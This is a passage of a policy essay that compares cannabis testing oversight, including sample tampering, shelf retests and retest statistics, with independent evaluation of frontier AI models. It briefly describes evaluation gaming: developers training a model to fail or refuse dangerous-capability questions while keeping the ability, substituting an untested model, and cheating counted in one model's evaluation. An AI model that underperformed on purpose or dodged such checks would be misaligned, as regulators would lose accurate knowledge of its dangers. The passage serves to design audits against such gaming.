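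The largest companies could avoid outside insurers. Google and Microsoft already insure some of their risks through subsidiaries known as captives. If a law accepted captives, the developer would in effect be hiring its own tester again.

Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that AI companies would own together. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to insist on good safeguards. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar case for holding AI companies jointly liable for catastrophes, and notes that many large American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete.

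A mutual with hundreds of law firms is easier to keep independent than one with five AI developers. No single developer would control the board of the AI mutual, but all five would want low premiums and quick releases. They might therefore agree on weak standards. The mutual's money would also come from the companies that a catastrophe could bankrupt.

Trout suggests that if a mutual failed, the government could require catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it jointly. Developers could not then shop around for lenient terms, because there would be only one insurer. That insurer would still need people who could test the models, and CSIS recommends licensed verifiers partly because insurers cannot do this work themselves. The insurer could hire the verifiers directly, and it would want accurate findings about any loss it might have to pay for. For dangers beyond the limit of its policy,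 someone who answers to the public would need to assign and pay the evaluator.

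## Regulator-held samples and repeat testing

Even if a common fund assigns and pays an AI evaluator, the developer still supplies the model. Cannabis regulators have the same problem with growers, who can send a laboratory something better than what they sell. Some states have changed who collects the samples, and others take products from shops and retest them.

### Who picks the sample

Colorado has let cannabis companies choose the samples they send for compulsory testing. The samples are supposed to match what the companies sell, but ProPublica reported that in 2024 officials found two dozen cases of companies breaking the testing rules. The companies had often submitted something different from what they sold, or used unauthorised chemical treatments.

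Justin Singer, who runs the Denver cannabis company Ripple, called the usual penalty "a $15,000 slap on the wrist". At Oregon's prices, a grower could earn back that fine by labelling 30 pounds of flower as 25% THC instead of 20%.

In February 2026, Colorado's Marijuana Enforcement Division discussed having independent laboratories or contractors collect the samples. Its lawyers had called such a change "impracticable" the year before, while fighting a grower's lawsuit.

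Laboratory staff already have to collect the samples in 26 states and the District of Columbia. This makes it harder for a grower to hand-pick the best buds, but the collectors still work for a company that the grower pays. Industry representatives told the Colorado regulators that other states had suffered scandals even with this rule. One representative, Stephen Cobb, said the problem in California ended only after regulators stepped in. Laboratory staff can also tamper with samples, as PREE's employees in Oregon reportedly did.

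Colorado legislators proposed a bigger change in April 2026. Senate Bill 161 would have required state regulators to collect products directly from dispensaries and moved oversight of laboratories to the health department, according to MJBizDaily's *How Colorado is cracking down on unreliable cannabis lab test results* (2026). It would also have made test results public and based the sales tax on THC content.

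The tax would have given growers a reason not to exaggerate potency. Five percentage points of THC in a pound of flower is about 23 grams, so at Oregon's prices a tax of roughly 2 cents per milligram would cancel the gain from a false label. A higher tax would tempt growers to understate potency instead.

Adam Foster, a lawyer for another cannabis company, objected that the sponsors had rushed the bill and combined too many changes. Foster wanted to wait for the results of a state pilot that was testing products already on shelves. On 28 April, a Senate committee voted 8–0 to postpone the bill indefinitely at the sponsors' request, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-161* (2026).

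Under a separate plan, Colorado was due to start testing for more chemicals in July, but it had not started by late September. That September, the manufacturer StayCon recalled 49 products because of methylene chloride, a solvent that can cause cancer. Osher (2026), in *Colorado Marijuana Company Voluntarily Recalls Dozens of Contaminated Products*, reported that some of them had first gone on sale more than a year and a half earlier. The owner of the laboratory that found the solvent had told the company and the state about it six weeks before the recall.

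In October, Colorado state auditors found that nearly 75% of the marijuana processed for sale from 2023 through 2025 had escaped pesticide testing. They blamed loose rules and inconsistent oversight, and said regulators had made too few random checks at dispensaries (Osher, 2026, *Colorado Marijuana Regulators Failed to Protect Consumers From Potential Contamination, Audit Finds*). Better sampling rules would not have detected pesticides in products that nobody tested.

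### Retests from the shelf in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission took 63 flower products from sale in 2026 and had laboratories test them again. A label counts as accurate if the new result is within 25% of the labeled figure, so flower labeled 20% THC can contain 15% to 25%. Thirteen products, about a fifth, differed from their labels by more than that, according to MJBizDaily's *Massachusetts cannabis regulators catch THC potency inflation in recent sting* (2026).

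At least four of the 13 labels overstated the THC. The largest of these errors appears in the Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission's *Shelf Audit Results and Intent to Limit Sales* (2026), a notice to the grower Mederi, whose joints contained less than half the THC listed on their label.

| Producer and product | THC on the label | Three retests | Average | Difference from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
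| Mederi, joints | 33.6% | 15.2%, 14.6%, 15.0% | 14.9% | −56% |
| Blue Collar Botany, joints | 27.6% | 18.9%, 16.6%, 13.4% | 16.3% | −41% |
| Holyoke Wilds, loose flower | 29.3% | 19.5%, 19.7%, 20.2% | 19.8% | −32% |
| Pure Industries, joints | 31.3% | 21.5%, 22.3%, 22.6% | 22.1% | −29% |

Ageing is a poor explanation for these gaps. All four are larger than the typical loss after a year in storage, and none of the retests found measurable cannabinol, the usual sign of old THC. Uneven samples explain more of the variation in Blue Collar Botany's joints, but even their highest result was below the 20.7% needed to pass.

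The Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission sent each sample back to the laboratory that had produced the original result, without naming the grower. The laboratories knew that a regulator was checking, because their certificates for the commission's samples list it as the client. Three laboratories tested the four products, so the overstated labels did not all come from one.

Retesting at the same laboratory is a good way to expose a grower that sent in unusually strong buds or a laboratory that inflated results for a particular client, but it can't expose a laboratory that reads 5 points too high for everyone, because the second result will also be too high. The commission could have checked for this too by sending half of each sample to a second laboratory.

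The 25% tolerance is also generous, since a grower could label flower containing 19% THC as 25% and still pass. Jeff Rawson of the Institute of Cannabis Science said many laboratory operators had expected nobody to fail the audit. But the share of bad labels across the market may be lower than a fifth if the commission picked products it already suspected.

The laboratory reported on Holyoke Wilds's flower on 19 May, but the commission did not send its notice until 14 August, 87 days later. It then barred sales of the remaining stock until the company relabelled it, processed it into something else, destroyed it or successfully challenged the result.

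A challenge gives some control back to the producer. According to the Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission, the producer prepares the new samples on video, and one of them goes to the original laboratory. If that result supports the label, the commission can order a confirming test at a second laboratory, which the producer chooses. A producer with a false label could therefore look for a lenient laboratory. The commission could prevent this by taking the samples and choosing the second laboratory itself.

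The Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission's *Shelf Audit Notices* page (2026) lists the companies that passed as well as those that failed. This rewards honest growers and lets outsiders check whether the regulator keeps returning to the same companies. The commission plans to add random tests for pesticides, heavy metals, mould and bacteria.

### Oregon and California

Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Audit, Compliance, and Random Testing*, Oregon's regulator can choose which samples a company must send for testing and which laboratory tests them. It can also demand a sample at any time. Growers still arrange routine testing. When the state allows random pesticide tests, for instance, the grower pays and can choose any licensed laboratory, according to Oregon Administrative Rules' *Licensee Testing Requirements*. A grower that chooses a laboratory to get a high result therefore risks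 a second test that it doesn't control, but this risk will deter growers only if officials use their power often enough.

The California Assembly's *AB 1965* (2026) would give the state's cannabis department similar powers. Officials could take products from shops for testing and would have to decide which batches need a retest. They could also check laboratories with blind proficiency tests, in which a laboratory receives material of known content disguised as an ordinary sample, or with round robins, in which several laboratories test the same material. A round robin would reveal the constant bias that Massachusetts's method misses.

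AB 1965 would cost in the low to mid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to an Assembly analysis. An association of cannabis companies sponsored the bill, and two committees approved it with no votes against. Honest companies have good reason to support retests because they lose sales to competitors with inflated labels.

### State laboratories

A regulator that relies on commercial laboratories for retests may be asking a laboratory to find fault with a competitor's work or its own. A state-run reference laboratory avoids this conflict but takes time to build.

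Maryland set up its laboratory in 2024. In April 2025 an outside body accredited it to test potency and moisture, and a year later extended the accreditation to microbes, heavy metals and solvents, according to the Maryland Cannabis Administration (2026). Moody on the Market's *Michigan marijuana testing lab closed after allegations of inflated potency levels* reported that Michigan expected to open its own laboratory in 2026. A reference laboratory could help Michigan defend its decisions. In 2021 the state recalled nearly 64,000 pounds of marijuana that Viridis had tested, but a judge overturned part of the recall.

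Oklahoma's legislature authorised a state laboratory in 2023, and the state spent nearly $5 million on it over three years. The state had originally promised to open it in 2025. In July 2026 the laboratory had equipment and accreditation but was still proving that its methods worked, MJBizDaily reported.

Chemists have measured THC and heavy metals for decades, yet these laboratories needed about two years or more to get ready. A public laboratory for AI would have to develop its methods while the models were changing. If each new test took two years to approve, it might be too easy, or aimed at the wrong danger, by the time it was ready.

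### How many retests are enough

A regulator doesn't have to retest everything. Let f be the share of a laboratory's results that are false, and n the number of results that the regulator retests at random. The chance of finding at least one false result is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fifth of the results are false, ten retests will catch at least one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That chance is about the same whether the laboratory issues 1,000 certificates or 100,000.

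| Share of results that are false | Detected with 1 retest | Detected with 10 | Detected with 50 | Retests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |

The retests must be random and unannounced, because a laboratory that knows which results the regulator will check can report those accurately and inflate the rest.

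The formula also assumes that a retest detects every false result and never fails an honest one. If it detected only half of the false results, ten retests would catch the dishonest laboratory 65% of the time instead of 89%. If honest results failed a retest 5% of the time by chance, an honest laboratory would have a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten retests. A regulator that required two failures before making an accusation would wrongly accuse the honest laboratory about 9% of the time and still catch the dishonest one about 73% of the time.

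Detection deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. The laboratory in the earlier example would stay honest with one grower if its chance of getting caught were above 10%. If a fifth of its results were false, one random retest would be enough. But if ten such growers wanted inflated results, even ten retests would not deter it, and the regulator would need a heavier penalty, such as closing the laboratory.

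### Keeping the model that the evaluator tested

Each of these safeguards has a rough equivalent for AI.

| Safeguard for cannabis | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone keeps part of the sample | A preserved copy of the tested model | Theft |
| A tracking number links the sample to its batch | A cryptographic fingerprint of the model | Harmless updates change the fingerprint |
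| The laboratory doesn't know whose product it has | The developer doesn't know the test questions | The developer's servers receive the questions |
| Officials take products from shops | Officials test the released model through ordinary accounts | Safeguards may hide what the model can do |

A preserved copy would let a regulator repeat an evaluation months or years later, after the developer had replaced the model. Storage is cheap because a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes, and that fits on an ordinary hard drive. The file also doesn't age, so it could remain testable for a decade. By comparison, when a Massachusetts producer challenges a shelf audit, the laboratory has to keep leftover cannabis for only 30 days, according to the Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission.

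Theft is a much bigger problem than storage. Someone who copied the file would have the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and a government office holding copies from every developer would be an especially attractive one. METR took weeks to notice that thieves were using one of its access keys, and that key only let them use models, not copy them.

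The developer could keep the preserved copy itself, provided that it couldn't secretly substitute another model. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would make a substitution detectable. It is a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 256 binary digits for a file of any size. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

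When an evaluation starts, the developer would calculate the model's fingerprint in front of the evaluator and send it to the regulator. If the regulator later ordered a retest, it would have the fingerprint calculated again. A match would show that the developer had supplied the original file. The developer could still claim to have lost the file, so the law would need to penalise that as heavily as a failed test. The developer would also have to keep the software that runs the model, because an old file may not work on newer systems.

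### Checking the model on sale

The same fingerprint could show whether the developer released the model that the evaluator tested. With it, LMArena could have seen immediately that Meta's ranked version of Llama 4 was not the one people could download. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a downloadable model, but most frontier models stay on the developer's servers, and customers see only their answers. To confirm which model is running there, an inspector would have to examine the servers, or the developer would need hardware that could prove which file it had loaded.

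A model's fingerprint can change without the model becoming more dangerous. If a developer compresses a model to run it more cheaply, the fingerprint changes completely even if the model behaves almost the same. It also changes after a small correction that makes the model safer. A mismatch should therefore lead to a short retest rather than a penalty.

A matching fingerprint also does not prove that the whole product is the same. Developers surround a model with hidden instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as web search. A developer could weaken a filter without changing the model file. The regulator would need a record of these parts, with a fingerprint for each, and would have to decide which changes were important enough to report.

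Outsiders can compare two versions of a model by sending both the same prompts, without seeing any files. Suppose the tested version gave harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, and the regulator wanted to check whether the rate had risen to 3% in the released version. It would need to send about 770 prompts to each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference by the usual standard. That is affordable, but the tested version has to remain available.

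The closest equivalent of a shelf audit would be for officials to open ordinary customer accounts and test the product as the public receives it. The developer couldn't prepare a special version because it wouldn't know which customers were officials. Its filters might block the tests or close the accounts, so the law would have to protect officials and their contractors from being locked out or sued. This method would mainly test the safeguards. Measuring what the model could do if someone got past them would require a version without filters, which only the developer can provide.

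### Secret questions

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to do well on them. In a dangerous-capability test, it could train the model to fail or refuse those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. A public body could prevent this by writing its own questions and keeping them secret.

The nonprofit ARC Prize (2025) already does something similar for reasoning puzzles. It tests selected models on a hidden set and recognises only those scores as verified. It has also recruited academics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, to audit the process. Five AI developers help fund its newest test, and ARC Prize says donations don't affect scores. The academic panel makes this easier to believe, though ARC Prize chose the panel itself. A public body that held questions about weapons or hacking would have a stronger claim to independence than ARC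 Prize if it took no money from developers and someone else appointed its reviewers.

Secret questions don't stay secret for long if the model runs on the developer's servers, because each question passes through them. The developer can promise not to keep or read the questions, but outsiders can't easily confirm whether it has. The public body could run the model on its own computers, which brings back the risk of theft, or use secure machines that neither side controls alone. Otherwise it would have to retire questions after each use and keep writing new ones. For biological weapons, writing them would take up the time of the same scarce experts needed to run the tests.

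### What government institutes can already do

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI can retest models, but mostly by agreement with the developer. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Such an agreement lets the institute retest models while the developer cooperates, but gives it no right to demand an old version or inspect a server.

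The institutes don't need permission to study models that anyone can download. They can keep an exact copy, remove the safeguards and repeat the tests whenever they like. But if they find a danger, nobody can recall the copies that other people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes.

The EU's AI Act gives European officials a power more like Oregon's. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, when it lacks the information to judge compliance or needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through an API or by other means, including access to source code. The FRONTIER Act would give American officials a similar power.

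Colorado's experience suggests that such powers achieve little without enough staff and fixed deadlines. An AI law could require a retest of every frontier model within, say, three months of release and another after any major update. Oregon has a more modest rule for cannabis, which requires every product to be tested for microbes at least once a year.

### Retesting every frontier model

A cannabis regulator has to rely on small samples because there are so many products. Assured alone reported more than 17,000 yeast and mould results in about a year. By contrast, repeating all of the roughly 166 outside evaluations in the funding study would cost about $83 million even at $500,000 each, which is about a fifth of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest in evaluation each year.

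The real cost should be lower, because many of those evaluations were quick benchmark runs, and a regulator could repeat only the tests that mattered most. Computing could still be expensive for tasks that take a model hours, especially if the regulator needs hundreds of attempts to detect rare behaviour. A fee on the largest developers could pay for this.

With so few models, the regulator could check every one, so developers couldn't escape by luck and evaluators would know that the regulator would always repeat their work. The detection formula would then matter less than the chance that a single retest would reveal a false finding.

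Frequent updates weaken this advantage. If five developers each released four models a year, a regulator could manage 20 retests. But if they also updated every model monthly, there would be 240 new versions a year, even with only each developer's latest four models on sale. The regulator could test each major release fully, run a short automatic comparison on each update, and do a longer test only when the model's behaviour had clearly changed.

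### When the second test disagrees

The Massachusetts commission could reject a label because everyone agrees on what THC is and how to measure it. Most AI dangers have no agreed test, so a second result may only add to the disagreement. If a government institute had retested GPT-5.6 Sol and counted the cheating differently from METR, the difference would not have shown that METR's figure was biased.

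A retest is most informative when it repeats the original procedure exactly. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model never gave dangerous help in 300 attempts, and a regulator testing what should be the same model, with the same prompts and scoring, gets dangerous help 5% of the time. At that rate, an honest evaluator would see no dangerous answers in only about one in five million tests of 300 attempts. The regulator would have good reason to suspect that the evaluator had misreported its results or received a different model.

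But if the evaluator used weak prompts, repeating them will give the same reassuring result. The Massachusetts audits have the same weakness when a sample goes back to a laboratory that gives everyone results that are too high. The regulator has to try a harder test to find out whether the original was too easy, and a developer can fairly object that the evaluator never claimed to have run the harder one.

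A regulator could reduce these disputes by keeping the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring rules along with the model. Another evaluator could then score the same answers without knowing the first result. If the two scores differed, the cause would be the scoring, not the model or the prompts. A new run with stronger prompts could show how much the first test had missed. Researchers could also test the preserved model with better methods as they invent them, although any danger they found might already have reached the public.
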